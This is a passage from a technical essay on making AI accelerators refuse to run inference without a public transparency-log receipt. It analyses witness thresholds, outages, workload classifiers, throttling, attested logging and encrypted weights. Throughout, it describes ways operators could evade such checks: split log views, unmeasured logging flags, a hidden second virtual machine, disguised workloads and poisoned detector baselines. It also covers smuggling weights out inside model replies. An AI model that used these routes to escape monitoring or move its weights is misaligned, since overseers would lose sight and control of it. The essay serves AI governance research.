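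The threshold needs care. Suppose there are n witnesses and the chip requires k signatures. An operator with two conflicting histories needs 2k signatures. Each honest witness will sign one history at most, while a dishonest one may sign both, so n witnesses of whom d are dishonest can provide no more than n + d. A split view therefore takes at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses. For five witnesses this gives:

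| Signatures the chip requires | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 |

If a receipt needs signatures from only a simple majority of five witnesses, one dishonest witness is enough for the operator to get two conflicting histories signed. The operator shows one history to two honest witnesses and the other history to the other two, and the fifth signs both. The calculation also assumes that investigators require as many signatures as the chip does. A parliamentary committee that accepted an unsigned copy of the log would have no protection, because the operator could give it a false one.

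Witnesses do not read the entries. transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* explains that a witness to a firmware log cannot tell whether the firmware is legitimate. A witness to a log of AI use would likewise sign a checkpoint that covered a false entry. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often do some of the checks on a log and then assume they have verified everything. The chip can check that the operator behaved properly, but somebody else has to read the entries, and whether they are true is a separate problem.

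Some logs do without outside witnesses by running inside a trusted execution environment, where protected code keeps a single history that the operator cannot fork. Microsoft's log works this way, and so does the one in CORDE. Anyone relying on such a log has to trust the environment and its manufacturer. Microsoft acknowledges that someone who broke the environment could in principle produce diverging versions of its ledger, and it recommends that users regularly check their old receipts against each other. A receipt scheme could use outside witnesses as well as a trusted execution environment, since witnesses can do their job whatever machine the log runs on.

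### A request, a session or a day

A chip could require a receipt for each request, session or day. More frequent receipts make the record more precise but add more delay. The table assumes that a log takes one second to add an entry, collect the witnesses' signatures and return the receipt. The one-second figure is illustrative, not measured.

| One receipt covers | Length of the work | Added by a one-second wait | What the entry can record |
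|---|---|---|---|
| A short reply | 0.3 seconds | 333% | Hash of the request |
| A long job | 30 seconds | 3% | Hash of the request |
| A session | 1 hour | 0.03% | Account, chip, model, time limit |
| A day | 24 hours | 0.001% | Account, chip, model, time limit |

A one-second wait is hardly noticeable in a 30-second job but makes a 0.3-second reply take more than four times as long. The wait slows agents more than their long running times suggest because they call the model repeatedly. In the CORDE tests, agents made an average of 18.5 calls to outside tools per task, and a task took about 154 seconds. A one-second wait before each of those steps would add 12% to that time.

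Real logs can be faster than this. Shiina and colleagues found that CORDE's ledger took an average of 43 milliseconds to confirm an entry, which would lengthen a 0.3-second reply by about 14%. But that ledger ran on three machines in one cloud region and had no outside witnesses. Signatures from witnesses on other continents would take longer, and a chip that requires signatures from four of five witnesses has to wait for the fourth-fastest.

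Using one receipt for a whole session or day avoids the delay but leaves most of the information out of the log. The entry is logged before the work starts, so it cannot contain hashes of requests that nobody has written yet. It could name the ministry, the model and the chip, but a committee would learn only that the ministry used a model it was already known to use. The chip would also need to detect the end of the session, which brings back the licence's cycle counter, set to 5.4 × 10^12 cycles for an hour at 1.5 GHz.

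A compromise would have the chip keep a running hash of every request during a session and withhold the next session until a log entry contained that hash. Honest users would wait once an hour, and the staff could not edit the list of requests afterwards without contradicting the log. The weak point is the last session, because the staff could let the minister finish and then switch the chip off for good. The log would then show a session that opened but never closed. An investigator could ask about it, but every power cut would leave the same trace. The investigator could also use the hash to check the requests only if the requests still existed.

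A busy service, which processes many users' requests together, could also log them in batches. The operator could arrange 64 requests in a small tree and log only its root, so that one receipt covered the batch and each request could still be proved with six more hashes. Batching would reduce the load on the log. CORDE's ledger levelled off at about 880 entries a second. A service that answered a billion requests a day would average about 11,600 a second and need fourteen such ledgers, but with batches of 64 it would need only one. Even without batching, a single log's proofs would contain at most 39 hashes, or 1,248 bytes, after a year at a billion entries a day.

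### When the log is down

A chip can verify a receipt without a network connection, but somebody has to fetch the receipt from the log. This is a problem for sites with no outside connection, such as military data centres. They could collect a month of licences on a storage device, but a receipt for each request requires contact with the log every time. An on-site log would remove the need for an outside connection, but the people it is meant to record would control it. Such sites would probably have to use receipts that cover a day or more, or exempt themselves.

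The damage from an outage depends on how many logs the chip accepts and how many it requires. Suppose that each log works 99.9% of the time and that failures are independent. A chip that relies on one log would be idle for 8.8 hours a year. If it needed receipts from both of two logs, as Chrome needs timestamps from at least two, the idle time would double to 17.5 hours. If it accepted a receipt from either of two, the idle time would fall to about 32 seconds, but one corrupt operator could hide an entry from the witnesses or lose it altogether. Requiring any two out of three is a reasonable compromise. The chip would be idle for about 95 seconds a year, but a minister who wanted to hide an entry would have to corrupt two operators. Actual idle time could be longer because failures aren't always independent, and one cut cable at the customer's site would block all three logs.

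A permanent failure of the log is worse. CORDE's ledger keeps its signing key inside the protected environments of its machines, and a majority of the machines must be working before it can add anything. If too many fail at once, the key may be lost. Shiina and colleagues then start a new ledger with a new key rather than try to recover the old one, and users can no longer verify the old records. An accelerator with the old key in its firmware would stop until its maker signed an update. If the key were etched into the silicon, the accelerator would never run again unless it also accepted another log.

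Restoring a log after a disaster can destroy evidence. According to Microsoft, the operator of its kind of ledger can start a successor after a disaster. A malicious operator could start the successor from an earlier point and so drop everything logged since. Microsoft advises users to check that their old receipts still match the new ledger, but the minister's staff would be the least likely to report a mismatch. Outside witnesses would be a better safeguard, because each one keeps a record of the largest version of the log it has signed and would reject a shorter one.

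### CORDE holds back data until the log confirms

CORDE, published in November 2026, is the nearest working system to a receipt-checking chip. Its software wraps data derived from a user's request in a protected type to ensure that the data is logged before it is disclosed. For example, when an agent wants to send a search query to a website, a library function submits the query to the ledger and returns a version that can be sent only after the ledger has confirmed the entry. The agent can send that version once, to the recipient named in the entry. Much the same rule would suit an accelerator if it governed running a model instead of sending data.

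Shiina and colleagues also show that running both the service and the log in trusted execution environments is not enough. A provider could run two genuine copies of the ledger, each able to pass attestation, then record entries in one and show users the other. CORDE prevents this by having each ledger generate its own key pair internally. Every copy of the inference service is bound to one ledger's public key and reports that key to users before they submit anything. Users then check their records against the same key. The equivalent for an accelerator would be a log key that is fixed in the firmware and also known to investigators.

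The main test ran the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on one H100 in Microsoft's cloud. An agent attempted the same 723 AppWorld tasks with and without CORDE. The average time per task was 153.66 seconds without CORDE and 154.34 seconds with it, an increase of 0.44%. Both runs made identical requests to the model and succeeded on the same 13% of tasks, so the low success rate came from the model and its set-up. The researchers compared 13,402 tool requests seen from outside with the ledger and found a matching entry for each one. They also made the ledger fail on purpose and confirmed that nothing was sent. The overhead was small partly because the model's own calculations took up nearly all the remaining time.

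However, CORDE controls disclosure, not computation, and it does not count an encrypted reply that only the user can read as a disclosure. The minister could therefore ask for the plan and receive it with no entry in the ledger, unless the agent looked something up while preparing it. The researchers also suggest that a provider could scale up by giving each customer a separate ledger, since users only need to see entries about their own data. That makes sense when the customer is the person being protected, but an investigator scrutinising a customer would first have to find out which ledgers exist.

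The device proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) has the same limit. It would capture all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. According to the paper, this does not directly prevent covert work, only the removal of the results. The paper suggests further taps on the internal network to record the data used in the calculations.

### Machines that accept only logged software

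Several systems already refuse software that is missing from a public log. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* runs larger AI models for iPhones and other devices, and the user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested software matches a release in a public log. Apple uses the log to show what its servers run, and it forbids them to keep any trace of users' requests. A record of use would break that rule, so a receipt scheme that covered ordinary people's phones would conflict with one of the better privacy designs in the industry. Restricting the scheme to data centres where insiders have direct access to the models would avoid some of that conflict.

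The Armored Witness, a small open-source device for running a witness, will not run a program without a log receipt. When it starts, each layer of software checks the next layer's signature and a log proof stored beside it before launching it, with no network connection. This is close to the proposal, but a program changes only when its developers release a new version, so the same proof works at every start and needs no nonce. Google (2023) describes a weaker arrangement for its Pixel phones, in which owners can check that their phone's firmware is in the log.

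*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) applies the same idea to models. Before a trusted execution environment serves a model, it downloads the model's audit records from a log, hashes the weights and aborts if the hashes don't match. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the prompt, the response, the model and its audit score. The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without the protection, and cost about 22 times as much as inference on a graphics chip. Schnabl et al. expect the overhead to fall to about five times on graphics chips that support confidential computing. But once a model has been admitted, it can answer any number of prompts without another log entry.

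*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls an inference server and smuggles a model's weights out by hiding them in ordinary-looking replies. The proposed defence logs each use of the model, recording the input, the output, the model version and the random seed, which fixes the model's random choices. A separate server then re-runs a random sample and flags words that the model would have been unlikely to produce. For a one-terabyte model, the researchers estimate that this would lengthen the theft from about a day to more than 200 days.

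Sampling works well when the record is complete. If 1% of messages carry stolen data, re-running 460 randomly chosen messages gives a 99% chance of including at least one that does. But a sample can't include a message that was never logged, and Rinberg and colleagues assume that the logging can be trusted. In an appendix, they sketch how to support that assumption with two Merkle trees, an "inference ledger" of every use and a "model ledger" of every version of the model. Whenever the inference server loads inputs, outputs or models into memory, it hashes them and checks that they are in the ledgers.

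This is the closest published description of a log check at the moment of inference, but it is only a few sentences long and does not specify what happens when a hash is missing. In the rest of the paper, the attacker controls the server that does the checking, which is a good argument for moving the check into the chip. One advantage of checking on the server is that its software can tell prompts and models apart, which the chip could not do.

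## Can a chip tell that it is running inference?

A chip has to recognize inference only if the receipt rule is limited to inference. If every job required a receipt, the chip could treat all work alike, as a licensed chip does when it counts work. But accelerators also run weather simulations, render films and train models, and few people would want a climate scientist's work to stop because an AI log was down. Limiting the rule to inference would avoid this. The chip would then have to distinguish inference from other work, even though the person sending the jobs might want it to fail.

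### What a chip has to go on

Software on the host cuts the text of a request into tokens and replaces each one with a number before the request reaches the accelerator. The accelerator looks up a list of values for each token, multiplies those lists by tables of weights, layer by layer, and produces a score for every possible next token. Firmware can measure the chip's temperature and the quantities that a licence meter might count, such as arithmetic, memory traffic and power.

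Those readings do not identify the user, the purpose or the owner of the model. Suppose the minister asks for a plan to stay in office and a student asks the same model for help with an essay. If their prompts are the same length, and so are the replies, the chip does nearly the same multiplications in the same order.

Cloud companies have a similar problem with their customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concluded that these companies could probably tell whether a customer was training or running models, and how much computation the customer had used, largely from data they already collected. To learn more, such as what data a customer trained on, they would need access to the customer's code and data. Ansari mentions classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but in settings where nobody was trying to hide it.

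### Reading a prompt, writing a reply and training

A model answers a request in two phases, called prefill and decode. During prefill, the model reads the prompt. It processes all the prompt's tokens together, so the chip can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for many tokens. During decode, the model generates the reply one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to go through all the weights again for every token.

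Reading a prompt and generating a reply put very different loads on the chip. If each weight takes up two bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition per token, the chip does one operation per token for each byte it fetches. That means up to 4,000 operations per byte when it reads a 4,000-token prompt, but only one when it generates a reply for a single user, or 128 when it serves 128 users at once. An H100 can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte from its main memory, so arithmetic limits the speed of prompt reading and memory usually limits the speed of generation.

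A training step starts with the forward pass, the same pass through the layers that a model makes when processing a prompt. The backward pass then computes how each weight contributed to the model's errors, and the optimizer update changes the weights.

| Work | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weight update | What usually limits speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a prompt | Many tokens at once | No | No | Arithmetic |
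| Generating a reply | One new token per user | No | No | Memory |
| Training step | Many tokens at once | Yes | Yes | Arithmetic, then memory during the update |

An inspector can look for hidden training by its two extra stages, the backward pass and the weight update. Hidden prompt reading has no such sign, because it is a forward pass, which every training step also includes. Generation is easier to recognise, since it produces one token at a time and uses memory heavily in a steady rhythm.

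Honest training often involves generation too. In reinforcement learning, which the leading laboratories use heavily, a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the training step adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. If training needed no receipt, the minister's request could be hidden among thousands of answers generated for training. The chip would do the same calculation for all of them, so even a perfect classifier could not separate the minister's request from the rest. A rule that exempted training could therefore exempt only the stages without generation, and the laboratory would need receipts for the others.

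### Studies of hidden training

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used only readings that Nvidia chips already provide. They sampled nine of them once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the chip and its host. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 that the researchers had disguised. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulations, rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

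A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, then classified 30-second stretches of these readings as training or other work with 98.2% accuracy. It correctly identified 98.9% of the training and mislabelled 3.06% of the other work as training.

How the readings changed over time mattered a great deal. In a separate test, Rahman and Tajdari measured only the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic for 286 jobs that were not training. About 35% of the jobs fell within the range typical of training, and prompt reading at 32-bit precision matched training almost exactly. A chip that relied on this ratio alone would often confuse training with other work.

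Over five rounds, they also invented disguises for training workloads and then retrained the classifier on them. The classifier detected every disguise it had been retrained on. When they left out one family of disguises at a time, average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% if they included attacks by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Detection of those informed attacks ranged from 43% to 87%. Training spread over several chips was much easier to detect, at 99.6% or better, because the chips have to exchange data in recognisable patterns.

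The owner's software could forge the readings that the classifier relies on. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. The probe took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. The 930 ordinary recordings covered seventeen open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and a classifier sorted them into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. For each test, they left the models being tested out of the classifier's training data.

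They then made 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. When tested on a kind it had not seen before, the classifier detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth, which mixed small weight updates into a stream of inference, only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the brief dip in power during a weight update raised this to at least 98%. That rule does not help identify inference, because inference does not update the weights.

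Only 170 of the 930 ordinary recordings were of inference, while 510 were of training and 250 were of non-AI work. This mix is sensible for catching illicit training, but it gives less evidence about the many forms inference can take. The models were also small by current standards (4 to 21 billion weights), and each ran on one chip.

### Looking for inference instead

A log gate has nearly the opposite job, since it must detect inference disguised as training, science or graphics. None of these studies disguised inference that way, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published such a test. The accuracy figures for hidden training are weak evidence of how well a gate would detect disguised inference, for three reasons.

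The first reason is that the errors have different consequences. If an inspector looking for illicit training mistakes prompt reading for training, someone has to check a false alarm. If a chip that demands receipts only for inference makes the same mistake, it lets a prompt through unlogged. The second reason is that the slowdown from a disguise is less of a deterrent for inference. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their disguises reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%, depending on the method and the model. At the upper figure, a month-long training run would take more than three months, which might well put a developer off. If hiding inference slowed it as much, the minister's 80-second request would take about four minutes and 20 seconds, which would not put a minister off.

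The third reason is timing. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier works almost as well with five seconds of readings as with thirty, but a model running at 50 tokens a second writes 250 tokens in those five seconds. A short reply might finish before the classifier had enough readings to identify the job. The chip could halt a longer job once the classifier recognised it, but the minister would already have read the first few paragraphs. A receipt check happens before the job starts.

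*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) comes closest to testing for hidden inference. Kimpson also put a current probe on an H200, but recorded permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, instead of training a classifier on forbidden work. The permitted work was generation, prompt reading and idling by one model with 168 million weights. Without any examples of training to learn from, the detector caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. It also caught all 188 bursts of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

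In one variation, Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings. The detector flagged every window of prompt reading, so it could find undeclared inference, at least when the declared work was generation and idling. But the result comes from a single run of about 14 minutes, nobody had tried to disguise the prompts, and the permitted jobs did not include training. It is still unknown whether prompt reading would stand out from declared training, which contains the same forward pass.

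Kimpson also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers on the new recordings. The version they had trained on disguises labelled 100% of the prompt reading as training, so a log gate that relied on it and exempted training would have let every prompt through without a receipt. Their original version mislabelled only 2.4% of the prompt reading, but it missed one of the hidden training runs entirely.

A log gate could use Kimpson's method by recording the training, science and graphics work that a data centre declares, then requiring a receipt for anything else. This is harder to evade than an ordinary classifier, because a hidden job has to look like one of the declared jobs, not just unlike inference. It would suit a site with a few fixed tasks, but a cloud company whose customers write new programs every day would struggle to record them all. Even repeated work changes from day to day, and when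 Kimpson used recordings from a single session, the detector flagged 29% of the same kind of generation on other days.

The operator can also contaminate the recordings of permitted work used to set the detector's alarm threshold. Adding 18 windows of training to 340 of permitted work completely hid the best-disguised training run, without raising extra alarms that might have warned the inspectors. Kimpson recommends that inspectors watch the recording sessions and later test the monitor with known examples of forbidden work. Even with clean recordings, permitted work scored between 0.39 and 0.68 on the detector's scale of strangeness, overlapping with the 0.66 to 0.71 range for all other work.

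### False alarms on 100,000 chips

In this example, 100,000 chips continuously run only training and scientific computing, which need no receipt. The firmware classifies each chip's activity every 30 seconds and halts the chip if it finds inference without a receipt. No study has measured how often such a classifier would mistake exempt work for inference, so the first row of the table uses the 3.06% rate at which Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other work for training.

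| Assumed error rate | False halts per day on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|
| 3.06% of 30-second windows | 8.8 million |
| The same, but the chip halts only after three flagged windows in a row | 8,300 |
| One per 8.8 hours, as in Kimpson's monitor | 270,000 |
| One per 240,000 hours | 10 |

In the first case, each chip would halt by mistake about every 16 minutes. If ten chips a day ran unlogged inference and the classifier caught them all, about one halt in 880,000 would be justified.

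The figure of 8,300 makes waiting for three flagged windows in a row look more effective than it is, because it assumes that errors are independent, and in practice they cluster. A fluid simulation whose memory traffic resembles generation will look like generation in every window, so its owner would be halted every time while others had no trouble.

Kimpson's figure is based on a single false alarm, which occurred while the chip was idle. The monitor raised no false alarms during declared generation, but that test lasted less than half an hour, so the result is consistent with a rate as high as 6.3 an hour, or 15 million a day across 100,000 chips.

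Ten false halts a day might be tolerable across the whole fleet, but at that rate a training run using 10,000 of the chips would stop about once a day, because chips in a large run have to wait for one another. Showing with 95% confidence that a classifier was that reliable would take about 720,000 chip-hours without a false alarm, or 1,000 chips running for 30 days. A chip maker could run such a test, but it would be harder to choose test workloads varied enough to represent everything customers do.

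A higher error rate is acceptable for a monitor than for a gate. Kimpson compares a monitor's alarms to anomalies under nuclear safeguards, where an unexpected reading leads to an inquiry and the operator may have a good explanation. A chip that halts on its own does so before the operator can explain.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold millions of chips designed to detect a workload their owners wanted to run. In early 2021, gamers could hardly find graphics cards because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. That February, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. The company said a secure exchange between the driver, the firmware and the chip would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

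Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver for developers with internal code that lifted the limit on some systems, and had to withdraw it. In May 2021 the company extended the limit to new batches of several other cards. Programmers of mining software recovered part of the lost speed within months. In early 2022, hackers who had stolen data from Nvidia demanded that it remove the limit, and that May the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored full speed on most of the affected cards. The contest ended in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

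The limit did hold back many miners for over a year, which may have been enough for Nvidia to get more cards to gamers. But Ethereum mining was unusually easy to detect. Every miner had to compute the same function, which read from scattered places in a table several gigabytes long, and a miner who changed the function earned nothing. People who run language models can change the model, the numerical precision, the number of requests handled together and the software, and still get a useful answer. Each of these changes alters the readings that a classifier depends on.

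Nvidia also had an advantage in detecting mining that a log gate would lack, because miners make money only by running at high speed for months. A disguise that halves their speed would defeat the purpose of mining. Rahman and Tajdari similarly consider it uneconomic to disguise large training runs heavily. But the minister needs only one answer, so he or she could tolerate the slowdown.

### Slowing generation without identifying it

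Since generation depends heavily on memory, a chip could slow it by delaying access to memory, without first detecting whether generation was running. Ma, Forzani and colleagues at Princeton simulated this in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), using a model of Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip. They wanted a way to limit an AI system that might be misbehaving without shutting down everything else on the chip.

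The most selective method adds a delay to the L2 cache, on-chip memory that holds copies of data from main memory. With the delay at eight times its normal length, the matrix multiplications typical of generation ran 80% slower, but those typical of prompt reading slowed by only 3%. During prompt reading, the processor has plenty of other arithmetic to do while it waits for data, but during generation it has little and sits idle.

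Other settings had the reverse effect:

| Resource cut to one-eighth | Prompt reading slows by | Generation slows by |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache speed (eight times the delay) | 3% | 80% |
| L2 cache size | 80% | 3% |
| Rate at which the L2 cache sends data | 66% | 19% |
| Access to each core's shared memory | 63% | 17% |

The hardware for this would be small. Each mechanism needs at most about 10,700 flip-flops (circuits that store one bit), and the one for shared memory needs none. A chip could switch settings in a single clock cycle and settle at its new speed within 80,000 cycles. Ma and Forzani put the settling time at about 50 milliseconds, but 80,000 cycles at the A100's 1,410 MHz take about 57 microseconds. Either time is short compared with a request that takes seconds.

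The researchers also tried the settings on six ordinary programs for science, graphics and format conversion. All but one, a physics program that relies on shared memory, slowed far less than the AI work. Switching off processor cores slowed nearly everything. So a chip could keep its cache delay high by default and restore normal speed whenever it received a valid receipt, and most scientists would hardly notice. Ma and Forzani leave open how a chip should detect when to slow down. In a receipt scheme, the chip would slow down whenever a receipt was missing, so it would need no classifier.

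An 80% cut in speed is far too weak for this purpose, however, because a patient minister could wait out even the 99% cut in RAND's licensing scheme. At a fifth of normal speed, the minister's 80-second plan would take six minutes and 40 seconds. A slowdown of this size would mainly hurt a company selling unlogged AI to thousands of customers.

The effect also depends on how many requests the chip handles together. The cache delay became less effective as the researchers increased one matrix dimension, which in generation is the number of users served at once. Somewhere between 512 and 1,024, the settings that slow prompt reading became more effective than the cache delay. A chip could apply both kinds of setting at once, but this would slow more of its other work. In the simulations, most pairs of settings also slowed the chip by less than their separate effects would suggest.

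These results all come from simulations of the main matrix and attention calculations, not of a complete model serving real users. Ma and Forzani expect the same weaknesses in newer chips, which also depend heavily on memory, but the size of the effects may differ. They did not simulate training. The cache delay might not slow it much, since its forward pass resembles prompt reading, and that would help a regulator who wanted to exempt training.

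### Telling one model from another

Even a chip that recognised inference perfectly would require a receipt for a spam filter as well as for a frontier model. If a regulator wanted to exempt small models, the chip would also have to estimate the size of the model it was running. Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *Wave* using performance counters, which record things like the number of operations and bytes loaded in each matrix multiplication. The sizes of the multiplications limit how big the model can be.

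The experiments published as code in sept-usc's *Wave* repository run on two consumer cards and an H100. They check whether a model is larger than a claimed minimum size or smaller than a claimed maximum, using claims 25% above or below the true size. They also include an attacker who splits the model's layers into smaller multiplications to make the model look smaller.

Rahman and Tajdari instead describe the task as telling families of inference apart, and report an accuracy of 87% to 93%. Their overhead was 1,200% to 5,300%, which would turn a 30-second job into one lasting between six and a half and 27 minutes. Most of that overhead probably comes from the tool, Nvidia's Nsight Compute, a profiler designed for examining a piece of code in detail, not for running all day. Firmware that read the same counters directly might have much less overhead, though it is unclear how much less.

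Size would not help identify the minister's model, because the version without safety filters may be exactly as large as the public one. Developers often change a model's behaviour by further training, which changes the values of the weights but not the number or arrangement of layers. Both versions would then produce almost the same power trace and counter readings. According to Computer Architecture Today, a blog on chip design, physical signals have revealed the architecture of models, but no known method can use them to recover the billions of weights in a large one.

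Outputs are not a reliable guide either. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that customers have difficulty detecting when a provider secretly replaces an advertised model with a cheaper one, because they usually see only their own questions and the answers.

The chip has an advantage over these customers because the weights are in its own memory. It can hash them and compare the result with a list, which is a much more exact test than any classifier. But slightly altering a single weight changes the hash without noticeably changing the answers, so a list of dangerous models that need receipts would miss an altered copy. A list of harmless models that are exempt would not have this weakness, because the chip would demand a receipt for any altered copy. A list could not exempt training in the same way, because every update changes the weights.

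## What the check can be attached to: the chip, the weights or the output

A receipt rule can work without recognising inference if a simpler test determines when a receipt is required. The chip's maker could require one for every job, not only inference. A model's developer could build logging into the software that serves the model and use hardware attestation to prove that a machine is running that software. The developer could also encrypt the weights and give the key only to machines that enforce logging. Or a chip designer could place a separate processor between the accelerator and the outside world to check for receipts. Each arrangement has different gaps that the minister's staff would need to look for.

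### A receipt for every job

If the chip runs nothing without a receipt, staff who send the minister's request without one get no output. This holds whether the model is a frontier developer's, a stolen copy or a free download, and the developer doesn't have to cooperate.

A job is hard to define. An inference server usually loads a model once and then feeds it requests for days, which the chip runs as one program that keeps reading data from the host. If one receipt covers the program, it also covers every request that arrives later. The firmware would therefore have to limit how much new data can enter under one receipt. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a similar limit for a different purpose, counting the arithmetic behind a model. Small amounts of unexplained data may enter, and the hardware keeps a running total. But a prompt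 of 4,000 tokens takes up only about 16 kilobytes, at four bytes a token, while a weather model may read gigabytes. A limit low enough to block the prompt would block nearly all other work too.

Most other work reads data that already exists, so it may not need a receipt for every input. A climate scientist, or a laboratory training a model, could arrange the input files in a hash tree, log the root once, and let each batch of data enter with a short proof that it belongs to the tree. A new request to a model would not be in any tree, so it would need its own receipt. Staff could not hide the minister's request among the answers a model generates during training unless they had put it in the tree beforehand, and then the logged root would commit them to it. Work that depends on live data, such as sensor readings, would still need constant receipts.

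The log would also fill up with entries that no investigator cares about. The staff could log the minister's request with the correct hash but describe it as a rainfall simulation. A committee might then have to demand the data behind a great many hashes to find the request.

### Software that logs every request

Inference software can distinguish requests to a model from other work, so it can log those requests without interfering with other uses of the chip, such as a climate scientist's. Gloria Z's sketch of attested logging works this way.

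The software would run in a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer. A program called a hypervisor can run several of them on one physical machine and can normally read their memory. A confidential virtual machine is a trusted execution environment large enough to hold a whole operating system, with memory that the hypervisor can't read. The processor signs an attestation report that includes the measurement, a hash of the software the virtual machine starts with.

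A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip loaded particular software at a particular startup, but not that the software does what its developer promised. To check that, an auditor has to read the source code, rebuild the program from it and confirm that its hash matches the attested one. The hashes will match reliably only if the build process gives identical results every time.

Even if the auditor has done all this, the minister's staff could try to keep their request to the attested machine from being logged by finding something that changes the software's behaviour without changing the measurement. For example, a program might read a setting at start-up that switches logging off for testing. If the measurement covers the program but not the setting, it will be the same whether or not the machine logs requests. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits strongly emphasised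 gaps of this kind when it audited WhatsApp's private AI design. The measurement has to include feature flags, environment variables and the program's start-up arguments.

Another problem is that a start-up measurement stays valid even if an intruder later breaks into the operating system and swaps a library or edits a configuration file. Tinfoil, a company that sells private inference, narrows both gaps with a small boot program that runs first. The measured start-up command commits to a configuration file, and the boot program enforces that file, collects attestation reports from the attached accelerators and adds the results to the signed report. A stripped-down operating system also helps, because it has no command shell or package manager for an intruder to use.

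A hash can fail to identify a model if it treats the weights as one long row of numbers and ignores the shapes of the tables they came from. For example, twelve numbers arranged in two rows of six would have the same hash as the same twelve in three rows of four, although the two tables give different results when a chip multiplies by them. An attacker could exploit this without breaking the hash function, so the scheme has to hash the shapes and their order along with the numbers.

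According to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a fresh hardware attestation for every inference would be slow, but there are two faster ways to prove each request separately. The protected environment can generate a signing key, attest to that key once, and then use it to sign a statement about each request. Alternatively, it can group many requests in a hash tree and attest only to the root.

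### A second virtual machine

The easiest way to evade attested logging is to run a second virtual machine without it. Staff can ask the hypervisor to start one while keeping the compliant machine running for everyone else. The regulator still receives perfect reports from the compliant machine, which can't report the other one because trusted execution environments are designed to keep virtual machines from reading each other's memory. Petrie and Aarne conclude that attested software in general makes records hard to falsify but can't prevent anyone from running different software.

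Gloria Z, who wrote the post on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how much computation a data centre could hide this way. If it has 10,000 chips that each do 10^15 operations a second, and 1% of that capacity goes to undeclared work, the hidden work runs at 10^17 operations a second. At that rate it would take 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, to reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has drafted. Gloria Z gives the figure as about 100 days and describes the calculation as very rough.

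The estimate concerns training, and hidden inference needs far less computation. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a model with 229 billion weights on four chips. If the minister's 4,000-token plan takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning first, the whole answer would need about 5 × 10^16 operations, even if the model used every weight for every token at two operations each. That is some 20 million times less than the treaty threshold. At 50 tokens a second, the answer would occupy four chips for 35 minutes, or 0.04% of the chips in a data centre with 10,000. Even an auditor who could account for 99.9% of the capacity would have no reason to notice.

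A regulator could require every chip in the building to attest that it is running approved software. That would work if the reports were continuous, but a 35-minute job could fit between two hourly reports. Gloria Z suggests other ways of accounting for capacity, such as power readings and surprise challenges. In one such challenge, a chip must quickly compute something from data that should be in its memory. A chip that had cleared the data to make room for another model would answer late. Some of these methods conflict with the privacy that confidential computing provides. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's confidential mode deliberately disables the detailed profiling and fine-grained timers that an auditor would want, because they could leak protected data.

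Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes putting simple recording devices on the network cables outside the chips, rather than relying on the chips for evidence. Cankaya, also at MIRI, expects that rival states would not trust commercial chips to resist foreign governments, or their own. The devices commit to hashes of all the traffic, and inspectors later demand the data behind a random sample. Cankaya argues that cheats are deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the gain.

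Sampling works better against prolonged cheating. A state hiding a training run has to avoid detection every day for months, but if inspectors re-examine 1% of the traffic, a single request from the minister has a 1% chance of being checked. The recordings would not stop that request, though they would help later investigators who knew which afternoon to look at, if the ministry had kept the underlying data.

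### Locking up the weights

The staff's second virtual machine is useful only if it can read a model. A developer can therefore leave the chip alone and lock the weights. Commercial software already does most of what this would take. In the design that Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes, a model travels and sits on disk in encrypted form, and a service known as a key broker decides who may open it. A receipt scheme could use the same sequence:

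1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to the broker. The encrypted file can then go anywhere.
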